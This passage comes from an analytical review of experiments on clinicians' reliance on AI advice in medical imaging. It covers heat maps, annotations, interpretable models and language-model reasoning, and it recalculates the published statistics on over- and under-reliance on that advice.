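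With 180 readings in each condition, a simple calculation from the counts gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.62. The published interval is about half as wide on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, which would ordinarily require about four times as much data. The statistical models therefore probably used more than these 360 readings, perhaps including mammograms with unaltered grades, or used a different definition of a biased decision. AuntMinnieEurope reports both sets of figures without reconciling them.

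Both the raw and adjusted ratios favour heat maps, and neither looks like the result of random variation between readings. But the adjustment does not protect against the effects of session order or mismatched maps.

Pesapane and colleagues also note that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use should be. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists follow bad advice in ordinary screening. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors may have occurred because radiologists misread the heat maps, gave too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or fell back on quick judgements under time pressure.

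Pesapane, the lead researcher, has since warned in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises residents to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and to treat a heat map as a reason to look at the image again.

### Heat maps that made no detectable difference

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had earlier compared separate groups of radiologists, which removes the problem of session order. They recruited 92 radiologists, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, to grade 15 mammograms online. Each radiologist graded each breast on the BI-RADS scale, giving 30 grades in all. The researchers made eight of the AI's 30 suggestions wrong, four too high and four too low. Six of these were off by one category, and the other two were off by two categories.

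The researchers randomly assigned participants to seven groups. They used three to test explanations: one group saw only the AI's suggestion, one also saw a heat map, and one saw the suggestion with a heat map and a bar chart of how much features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly contributed to the grade. They gave the other four groups both explanations and used them to test whether videos praising or criticising AI would change how people used it.

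Across all seven groups, radiologists gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors. Six of the seven groups had access to heat maps, so the 28% comes mostly from radiologists who could have consulted one. This rate is within the range Dratsch and colleagues found among radiologists with no explanation.

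This test is weaker than might be expected from the number of participants. Equal groups would have had only about 13 radiologists each. The comparison between groups also counted all errors, including those made when the advice was right, although an explanation can have different effects when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that the uneven mix of right and wrong suggestions limited their analysis within each group.

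Still, the study would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in Milan. If heat maps had cut the error rate on wrong advice from 72% to 36%, total errors would have fallen by nearly ten percentage points. With 13 radiologists per group giving 30 grades each, the study had a reasonable chance of detecting a change of that size but could easily have missed a smaller one.

The researchers also recorded what the radiologists opened, which was not among the Michigan study's outcomes. The AI's suggestion, the heat map and the bar chart all stayed hidden until the radiologists asked for them. Radiologists consulted the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the group with both explanations mostly used only the heat map.

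The most common sequence, at 52%, was to open the heat map first and the AI's suggestion afterwards. Radiologists who did this were using the map to find suspicious areas, since they couldn't yet check an answer they hadn't seen. By the time they saw the suggestion, they had already looked at the areas the map highlighted. Pesapane and colleagues presented the grade and the map together, which may have made them easier to compare.

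Radiologists who consulted a wrong suggestion and still gave the right grade spent an average of 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds overall. This fits the idea that rejecting bad advice takes extra work, but it doesn't prove that slowing down would help, because the radiologists who took longer may have been more careful to begin with.

A senior radiologist, not a model, drew the heat maps in this study by hand, colouring the areas most likely to contain disease red. If those drawings followed the real abnormality, a breast that the AI had graded too low would have had a red area despite the low grade. The participants would then have had much the same clue that may have helped the radiologists in Milan, yet the participants' errors did not detectably fall. They may have been less able to use the clue, since more than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week,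 whereas the Milan radiologists specialised in breast imaging.

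## Annotated head CT scans and the cost of ignoring correct advice

Radiologists who follow wrong advice can miss cancers they would have caught alone, but clinicians also lose accuracy when they reject correct advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues concluded from an experiment with head CT scans that rejecting correct advice does more harm than following wrong advice (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 2024). *The Lancet Digital Health* published the finished trial in 2026.

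The 125 participants came from ten countries and looked for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). Fifty were radiologists, and the rest were physicians in other specialties or medical trainees. The participants' average age was 28.5, so many of the radiologists were probably early in their careers. Everyone read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's advice alone, and with the advice plus annotations on the scan. The researchers randomised the order, so practice is a less likely explanation for the results than in the Milan and Oxford experiments, where the explanations always came last. The AI's advice was right on 40 of the 50 cases.

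Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives these results:

| Measure | What the researchers compared | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct answer | Correct annotated advice against no AI | 1.84 times as high (1.49 to 2.28) |
| Confidence | Correct annotated advice against no AI | +0.15 points (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Reading time | Correct annotated advice against no AI | −1.81 seconds (−3.78 to +0.16) |
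| Rated usefulness | Annotated advice against plain advice | +0.12 points (0.04 to 0.20) |

An odds ratio of 1.84 would raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to about 81%, or from 90% to about 94%. But it doesn't show what the annotations contributed, because the readers who saw them also saw the advice. It also covers only the cases where the advice was right. Because the question was yes-or-no, doing better on those cases just means agreeing with the AI more often.

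### What the annotations added

The table directly compares annotated advice with plain advice only on usefulness, which readers rated slightly higher with annotations. Less expert readers found the annotations especially useful. These ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, because Kayser's readers preferred written explanations even though they caught the fewest errors with them.

Gaube and colleagues go further in the preprint, finding that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did contain a bleed. They do not claim that the annotations reduced over-reliance, and a hospital would need that reduction if it expected clinicians to catch the AI's errors.

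Annotations may help with difficult bleeds because they show the reader where to look. If the AI correctly reports a bleed without marking it, a reader who searches and finds nothing may reasonably conclude that the AI is wrong. The boxes apparently helped in the same way with the broken rib in the Johns Hopkins experiment.

Some participants in Germany thought aloud or had their eye movements tracked as they read. These methods can help distinguish a reader who never looked at the bleed from one who looked at it and decided it was harmless. Annotations should help the first reader more. The preprint's main clue about the cause is that under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, but uncertainty may not have made people dismiss the AI. A faint bleed would make readers both less certain and more likely to be wrong, whatever they thought of the advice.

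Annotations also didn't clearly save time, which Yesil attributes to the effort of checking them. Such checking would be a good sign, since the Johns Hopkins physicians decided faster with boxes and didn't slow down when the advice was wrong. But the trial's timing result covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether readers took longer when the AI was wrong.

Expertise probably affects how much readers gain from AI assistance. *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested another bleed detector in a crossover trial. Non-radiologists improved the most, while neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain, showed no significant improvement.

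### Which mistake costs more?

On a yes-or-no question, dismissing correct advice produces one error, and so does following wrong advice. Under-reliance can therefore cause more errors than over-reliance only by happening more often. In this trial the AI was right on 40 cases and wrong on ten, so readers had four times as many chances to dismiss correct advice as to follow wrong advice. A reader who dismissed the correct advice on a quarter of the 40 cases would make ten errors, as many as a reader who followed the AI on all ten wrong cases.

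Let u be the share of correct advice that readers dismiss and o the share of wrong advice that they follow. With q again standing for the share of cases the AI gets right, under-reliance causes more errors when

qu > (1 − q)o, or equivalently q > o / (u + o)

Two of the chest X-ray experiments provide real rates to put into this formula. Kayser's readers, when they saw advice alone, dismissed 26.2% of correct advice and followed 47.3% of wrong advice. In the Johns Hopkins experiment by Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in 11.3% of readings with correct advice and 75.1% of those with wrong advice. If those rates stayed the same while the AI's accuracy changed, 1,000 X-rays would produce these errors:

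| Share the AI gets right | Kayser: errors on correct advice | Kayser: errors on wrong advice | Johns Hopkins: errors on correct advice | Johns Hopkins: errors on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 249 | 24 | 108 | 38 |
| 90% | 236 | 47 | 102 | 75 |
| 80% | 210 | 95 | 91 | 150 |
| 60% | 157 | 189 | 68 | 300 |

If the AI were right on 80% of cases, as in the head CT trial, Kayser's readers would make about twice as many errors by dismissing correct advice as by following wrong advice. The Johns Hopkins physicians would make more of their errors by following wrong advice. Dismissing correct advice becomes the larger source of error once the AI is right on more than about 64% of cases for Kayser's readers and 87% for the Johns Hopkins physicians. The trial's 80:20 mix of correct and wrong advice therefore favours its conclusion but doesn't guarantee it.

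At 95% accuracy, under-reliance causes more errors than over-reliance in both groups, and the same would probably hold for most clinicians using a very accurate system. This is only because wrong advice is so rare at that accuracy. In both experiments, clinicians were much more likely to err on a given case when the advice was wrong, so the result doesn't mean that they are naturally too sceptical.

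The calculation assumes that people treat advice the same way however often it is wrong. They may become warier as a system gets worse, though perhaps not by much. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. At the start, the physicians were wrong on about 19% of cases and the AI on 10%, so at least nine of those 19 percentage points came from cases where the AI was right. By the end, all of the physicians' errors were on cases where it was wrong. Only 37.5% of the physicians said that the system had got worse, even when the researchers asked them directly. Few AI systems would fail so abruptly in practice, but the experiment shows that the balance between the two kinds of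 error can reverse completely.

### Costs compared with what?

When a radiologist ignores a correct warning about a bleed they would have missed alone, the result is the same as without the AI. But when they follow wrong advice on a scan they would have read correctly, the AI causes the error. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should care most about the errors it causes, while one that already owns it loses accuracy in both cases.

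The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that report separate results for correct and incorrect advice. It found that incorrect advice often lowered performance, though experts were less susceptible.

Yesil instead compares clinicians with the AI alone, and describes them as doing worse because they override correct predictions. They do worse whenever they reject more correct answers than wrong ones. A reader in the trial who rejected eight correct answers and five wrong ones would get 37 of the 50 cases right, while the AI alone gets 40. Deferring more would remove most of the shortfall, but the AI's score of 40 depends on the mix of right and wrong advice in the experiment.

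The same pattern appeared in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately* (2025), where radiologists reading prostate MRI scans with AI did worse than the AI alone. But combining the answers of several such human-AI teams did better than the AI, so the radiologists' judgement still contained something the model lacked, which would be lost if they were simply told to defer.

*Calibrating Reliance* offers broader support, covering over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and gastrointestinal endoscopy. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more consequential than following bad advice. But participants judged cases before seeing the AI's advice, an order that made the radiologists in Fogliato's study agree with the AI less. It probably made under-reliance look more common than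 it would be in a clinic.

Gaube and colleagues had earlier raised the opposite concern. Their 2021 chest X-ray study used almost the same mix of right and wrong advice as the head CT trial, yet they wrote in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* that physicians "were not able to effectively filter inaccurate advice". Both conclusions can be true. Physicians can be poor at spotting wrong advice and still make most of their errors by ignoring good advice, because they receive much more of it.

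### False alarms in routine use

Radiologists in a hospital may dismiss a bleed warning because earlier warnings were false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed radiologists who used a bleed detector in a national service that reads scans remotely. The radiologists said false alarms were a heavy burden, and they trusted the tool only conditionally.

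An AI can be right on most scans even if most of its warnings are false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, an AI that detects 45 of them and correctly clears 94% of the other 950 will raise 57 false alarms. It will be right on about 94% of all scans, but on only 45 of its 102 warnings. A radiologist would have good reason to doubt those warnings, although dismissing one of the 45 real ones could be disastrous. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on whether the AI reports a bleed or clears the scan, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference.

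Radiologists would also gain little by deferring more to software that performs worse than they do. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH* reports on an AI system for prioritising head scans with suspected bleeding. Radiologists alone outperformed the AI alone, and using it did not improve their diagnostic performance or reporting time. The case against under-reliance is strongest when less expert readers use an AI that outperforms them.

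### Arrows with only correct advice

Internal medicine and emergency physicians gained 5.7 percentage points from arrows in the 2023 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. All the advice was correct, so the gain shows how far arrows can reduce under-reliance, at least on this small set of X-rays. The analysis excluded two of the eight X-rays because they appeared without an arrow.

The experiment also tested whether physicians dismiss advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers labelled half of the advice as coming from an AI and half from a human radiologist. In the 2021 study, radiologists had rated advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. In 2023, physicians rated advice labelled as AI slightly higher than advice labelled as human, and they were most accurate when the advice was annotated and carried the AI label. A general dislike of machines therefore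 probably doesn't explain why physicians ignore good advice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* attributes the gains of 5.7 and 3.4 points to the AI label instead of the arrow. This appears to be a mistake, because the article introduces the figures as evidence that explanations helped and quotes the researchers crediting the annotation.

### Boxes from a model built to be interpretable

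Inherently interpretable models make the explanation part of the calculation, so developers don't have to construct one afterwards. The Oxford ultrasound model that compared images with stored prototypes was one example. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built another for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that diabetes can cause. The disease's early signs are tiny, such as microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels.

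Their model, a sparse BagNet, treats a photograph of the retina as many overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from an image of 512 by 512. It gives each patch a number for how much evidence of disease it contains. If Aᵢⱼ is the number for the patch at row i and column j, and there are N patches, the model's score is their average:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Training penalizes the model in proportion to the total size of these numbers, which pushes most patches' values towards zero and concentrates the evidence in a few places. In a hypothetical image with 100 patches, one might have the value 30, two the value 10, and the rest zero. The score would be 0.5, with 0.3 of it coming from a single patch that the clinician can inspect.

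Grad-CAM maps can also add up to a network's score, apart from a constant. But in a standard network, the value at one position may draw on much of the image, so a bright spot doesn't prove that the evidence was there. A BagNet patch draws only on its own 33 by 33 pixels, so the map is faithful about location, although it doesn't show what the model detected inside a patch. This design loses little accuracy when the signs of disease are small. The model was right on 90.6% of test images, compared with 91.4% for a standard network. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the model may explain advanced disease badly, because the lesions can then cover large parts of the retina.

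The software draws boxes around the patches with the most evidence, up to 12 of them. About 94% of these boxes contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% of boxes from a heat map computed afterwards on the standard network.

The boxes also looked reasonable when the model was wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 30 images that were labeled healthy but that the model had confidently called diseased. The patches typically contained real abnormalities related to retinopathy, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Some of the labels may be wrong, since microaneurysms alone can count as mild disease. A faithful explanation of a false alarm can therefore point to the kind of lesion a clinician would expect. Kayser's readers were most easily misled in that situation.

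Six ophthalmologists then judged images alone, with the model's prediction and confidence, and with boxes as well. Each condition had 60 images, 20 from each of three grades, and the researchers chose them so that the model was wrong on a quarter. The last grade's figures follow from the totals:

| Images | Accuracy alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
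| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the prediction. Boxes added 2.8 points overall, which could easily be chance. They seemed to help most with mild disease, where the signs are hardest to find, but the 11.7-point gain over predictions alone wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). With boxes, the ophthalmologists did slightly better than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model, so they corrected at least as many of its errors as they introduced of their own.

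Djoumessi and colleagues also report that boxes clearly improved accuracy over predictions alone on images the model got right (p < 0.0001), but made no detectable difference on images it got wrong (p = 0.95). The first result is hard to reconcile with the totals. The six readers gave 273 correct answers out of 360 with predictions alone and 283 with boxes, a gain of only ten. If nearly all ten came from the 270 readings with correct advice, accuracy on those readings rose by about four percentage points, too little to produce a p-value that low.

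The result for wrong advice comes from only 90 readings per condition, so boxes could have raised or lowered accuracy by more than ten points without the study detecting it. The paper's conclusion that the model's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions is therefore too strong. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper, and they may have understood the boxes better than most ophthalmologists would.

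The clearest effect of the boxes was on speed. Working alone, readers took 15.2 seconds per image, compared with 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with boxes. They were also faster with boxes than with the prediction alone when the model was wrong (p = 0.003), so the boxes did not lead them to spend more time on its mistakes.

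## Step-by-step reasoning from language models shown to radiologists

A box can show an ophthalmologist where a lesion is, but not why it points to one disease rather than another. A large language model can write out a step-by-step argument for its diagnosis, called a chain-of-thought. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when they could read such an argument. The researchers concluded that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. This result is much more hopeful than the one Kayser and colleagues reached with shorter written explanations. The published figures support the gain in accuracy but give little evidence that it came from catching errors.

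The 101 participants were US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, a quiz for doctors. Each case had a few lines of patient history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4. For the first kind, the researchers used the prompt "Diagnose the patient." For the second, they asked for a list of diagnoses with explanations, and the model gave five, ranked from most to least likely. For the third, they asked the model to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

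One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and growths in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. In the step-by-step version, GPT-4 went through her symptoms, scans and history and concluded that she had an eye melanoma that had spread. In the ranked version, it listed metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma among its five diagnoses.

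The plain version named a cancer that had probably started in the eye and also gave two sentences of support. Across all cases, the plain answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the reasoning and 209 for the lists, so the experiment partly compares short explanations with long ones.

| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | Accuracy of the model | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
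|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Radiologists rated all three kinds of output about equally helpful, so a preference for one format can't explain the difference. As in several earlier experiments, the model alone did better than any group of radiologists using it.

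### Where the gain came from

The 7.2-point gain over the bare answer could mean that radiologists caught more of the model's errors. They might also have accepted more of its correct answers, or the model might have made fewer errors to begin with. Spitzer and colleagues recorded how often the radiologists gave the model's diagnosis as their own, and they graded each diagnosis and its explanation separately:

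| Diagnosis | Explanation | Bare answer | Ranked list | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only its answer. Across all of the model's wrong diagnoses, the answer-only group followed it about 28% of the time. The reasoning therefore shows no advantage over the answer alone in helping radiologists catch the model's errors.

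These figures come from very few cases, since the model was wrong on five patients in the version without reasoning and on four in the version with it. If the readings are treated as independent, reasoning could have changed how often radiologists followed wrong advice by anything from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 15. The experiment provides no evidence of a useful effect, but it can't rule one out.

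The group sizes and percentages also make it possible to work out where the 7.2 points came from. With reasoning, the model was right on 16 cases, and the radiologists gave its correct diagnosis in about 340 of 368 readings, or 92.4%. With the bare answer it was right on 15, and they gave its correct diagnosis in about 320 of 360, or 88.9%. In the formula for total accuracy, qa + (1 − q)b, the first term is then

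0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9% with reasoning

0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7% with the bare answer

The difference is 7.2 points, the entire reported advantage. About 4.4 points come from the one extra case the model got right, and the other 2.8 from radiologists accepting its correct answers more often. The cases it got wrong added the same amount to both groups' totals. The reasoning group had four such cases rather than five, so its accuracy on them must have been slightly higher, but by six points at most, and the two groups' sets of cases were not identical.

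These radiologists had to name the disease, so they could reject the model's wrong diagnosis and still give another wrong one. Those who saw the reasoning rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses. This group's overall accuracy was below the model's 80%, so they can have been right in at most about 30% of the readings where the model was wrong. More than half of their rejections must therefore have ended in a different wrong answer.

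The radiologists don't appear to have checked the steps very closely. When the diagnosis was right, a wrong explanation changed how often they followed it by only about three percentage points, an effect Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge was limited. In the eye case, one step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contains no pathology result, only a statement that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue. A radiologist who already suspects melanoma may notice that this step is unsupported and still agree with the diagnosis, so following the advice doesn't prove that the radiologist missed the flaw.

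LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' own institution, claims more than these figures support. It says step-by-step explanations make physicians more likely to recognise errors, and warns that short answers and plain lists can foster misplaced confidence. The figures fit this account for lists but not for short answers, because radiologists who saw short answers followed wrong diagnoses no more often than those who read the full reasoning.

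### Two checks on the model's own accuracy

The model's accuracy differed between formats, and Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the influence of this difference in two ways. First, they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists' accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Reasoning no longer had a statistically detectable advantage, and accuracy was slightly higher with the list.

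The percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, and the model must have been right on nearly all of them. One wrong diagnosis from the model would probably have misled about 20 of the 30 radiologists who saw lists, yet that group made only ten mistakes in 240 readings. The check therefore tests whether a longer explanation helps when every group gets the same correct diagnosis, and any such help was too small to detect. With so few model errors in the set, it can't test whether reasoning helps radiologists catch them. Spitzer and colleagues object that the check also excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference, which is a fair point about the total gain.

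The second check kept all the cases and used a regression to adjust for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the bare answer (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5), and 2.8 times as high as with the list (1.9 to 4.0). This suggests the model's higher accuracy is not the only reason for the gain.

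But the regression gives each format one overall effect across right and wrong advice, so a format that only made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses would also do well. Among readings with correct advice, the odds of a right answer were 340 to 28 with reasoning and 320 to 40 with the bare answer. That is an odds ratio of 1.5, already close to the adjusted figure. The adjustment also requires assuming that a correct diagnosis from the model helps about equally on every case, but it probably helps far more on cases that few radiologists could solve alone.

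Spitzer and colleagues prompted the model separately for each explanation format, as a hospital might, so the advice changed along with the explanation. A cleaner experiment would have the model reason through each case once, then show some radiologists the full reasoning and others only the final diagnosis. Both groups would see the same correct and incorrect diagnoses, so any difference between them would come from reading the reasoning.

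The extra correct case may have been luck, since the difference between 16 and 15 out of 20 is far from significant. But models often answer better when they reason first. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Ozden, Colak and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 identified 60.7% of anatomical structures on radiological images in its normal mode and 77.6% in its thinking mode. A hospital could get that benefit without showing the reasoning to anyone.

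### Five ranked diagnoses

Doctors learn to list several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on the first one that comes to mind. Radiologists who saw a ranked list from an AI still followed wrong advice in 63% to 80% of readings. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers take the five listed options as complete and stop thinking of others. They cite research that found people tend to overlook causes left out of a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure.

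The eye case shows how this could happen. A radiologist reading the list would have found reasons against lymphoma, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, a label marking metastatic carcinoma as the best fit, and nothing to suggest melanoma.

However, the list group also did badly for simpler reasons. The first diagnosis on the model's list was correct in only 65% of cases, compared with 80% for the diagnosis given with step-by-step reasoning, so radiologists who accepted the top answer were bound to do worse. In three cases, the correct diagnosis was second on the list.

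The 80% figure for following wrong advice also needs some caution. The paper defines following a list as giving its first diagnosis. But the percentages reported for correct advice are impossible for 30 radiologists reading the 13 cases where the first diagnosis was correct, though they fit the 16 cases where any of the five listed diagnoses was correct. If the researchers counted a match with any of the five, the list group had five ways to follow wrong advice and the other groups had one. The list may still have misled radiologists more, but the true gap could be much smaller than 80% versus 30%.

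Lists can help when the task is to consider more possibilities. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes an experiment by Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich in which 12 doctors each read 40 brain MRI scans. The doctors wrote down their findings and the three most likely diagnoses. They then saw suggestions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had generated from those findings, and could revise their diagnoses.

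| Readers | Correct diagnosis among their three, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The neuroradiologists' gain could be due to chance. Doctors in this experiment could include a good suggestion among their three answers without giving up their own favourite, whereas Spitzer's radiologists had to commit to a single answer. The reported results also don't separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so they don't measure over-reliance.

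### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital looked more directly at what happens when a model's diagnosis is well argued but wrong. Ten readers of differing expertise interpreted 100 chest cases, first without help and then with a language model. The cases included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans.

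According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the cases came from a Korean teaching collection, the readers chose from a set of possible diagnoses, and the researchers randomly assigned one of two models. GPT-5 received clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right on 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o received the same clinical details and the images themselves, and was right on 27%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

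The researchers scored the quality of each rationale, the model's written case for its suggestion, and compared the scores with what readers did. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* gives the results as odds ratios:

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
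| Higher reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Higher reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

Better rationales were associated with less under-reliance and, more strongly, with more over-reliance. Suppose readers reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. Based on the odds ratios, a better rationale would lower the first rate to about 25% and raise the second to about 42%. Because the second change is larger, readers would make fewer of these errors overall only if the model is right on more than about 72% of cases. GPT-5 with an expert's description would be just above that threshold, and GPT-4o with the images would be far below it.

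One patient was a 50-year-old woman with a lump at the front of the chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma instead. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5, described a well-defined nodule that crossed the pleura and the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. A reader who checked the scan would have found a nodule much like the one described, because those features can fit either tumour. Clinically correct text misled Kayser's readers in the same way.

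The same quality can also help readers correct a wrong diagnosis. Three of five readers working without the model misdiagnosed a 61-year-old man with diabetes who had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. The model identified the infection and cited a ring-shaped shadow and rapidly forming cavities in the lung, in a rationale that scored 5 out of 5. After seeing it, all five readers chose the right diagnosis.

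Unlike in the chest-wall case, every wrong diagnosis shown to Spitzer's reasoning group came with a wrong explanation. This may partly explain why that group followed wrong advice no more often than the group shown only the answer. Spitzer and colleagues compared long reasons with short ones, while Song and colleagues compared good rationales with poor ones and had no group that saw only the suggestion.

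### Did the rationales cause the errors?

Song and colleagues measured the quality of the rationales but did not assign it at random. A model can produce a good rationale for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis closely resembles the right one, and readers are likely to confuse the two even without the model. Some of the four readers who accepted synovial sarcoma may have chosen it in the first session. If so, the difficulty of the case explains both the rationale's high score and the readers' errors.

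Differences between the two models could create a similar pattern. GPT-5 probably wrote better rationales than GPT-4o, and it was also right nearly three times as often. Readers who used it therefore had reason to accept more of its suggestions, including the wrong ones, even if they ignored the quality of its rationales. The researchers adjusted for several factors at once, which may have removed some of this effect. To settle the matter, they would need to write a strong and a weak rationale for the same wrong suggestion and randomly assign one to each reader.

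The persuasion account is still plausible because quality was linked to both kinds of reliance in the directions that account predicts. Case difficulty alone would explain only part of these links.

Expertise seems to have offset much of the harm. The odds ratios for accepting a wrong suggestion were 0.54 for a step up in expertise and 1.71 for a step up in the quality of a misleading rationale, on the researchers' scales. Their product is 0.92, so the two effects roughly cancel. Experience also partly protected the mammography readers in Dratsch's study. But expertise was not randomly assigned either, and with only ten readers, one or two unusually careful specialists could account for much of the effect.

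Readers also used the models better when the model's stated confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82), although this had less effect on experts. Confident suggestions were presumably correct more often, which would make following them a sensible rule.

### Reasoning about the image or the text

According to AuntMinnie's summary, the experts' descriptions raised the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the researchers changed the model as well as the input, so part of the increase must come from GPT-5. The same group tested the effect of the input alone in a smaller study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro throughout. The medical education site Omnicuris reports that the model was right on 52.7% of 93 difficult chest cases when it received the images and 63.9% when it received readers' descriptions of them, an increase of 11 points, compared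 with 49 when the model also changed.

In that study, five thoracic radiologists and five residents described each case themselves and then saw the model's ranked diagnoses and reasons. The model scored 67.3% with the thoracic radiologists' descriptions and 60.4% with the residents'. After seeing the model's output, the residents improved from 56.8% to 65.2%, above the model's 60.4%, while the thoracic radiologists' accuracy did not change detectably. According to the journal's notice of the study (AJR, 2026), using a language model can either improve or hinder performance, so some readers may have got worse even where the average did not change.

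A model that works only from a radiologist's description of an image can correct faulty reasoning about what the radiologist saw, but it cannot detect a nodule the radiologist missed. Its rationale will also tend to sound right to the radiologist because it consists largely of their own observations.

A model that receives the images may still reason mostly from the text. In the eye case, every clinical finding in GPT-4's argument, including what the scans showed, already appears in the written description. AuntMinnie's *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases* describes a 2024 study by Pae Sun Suh and colleagues that used the same quiz as Spitzer's experiment. The models were about as accurate without the images as with them, and their accuracy fell when the text was shorter.

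Spitzer and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised their cases. It completed truncated case descriptions very poorly, and worse than medical passages from Wikipedia. But a model can solve an unfamiliar case from a detailed description. Their results may therefore apply better to diagnosing from known findings than to spotting the findings, which readers of mammograms and head scans often fail to do.

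### Newer models

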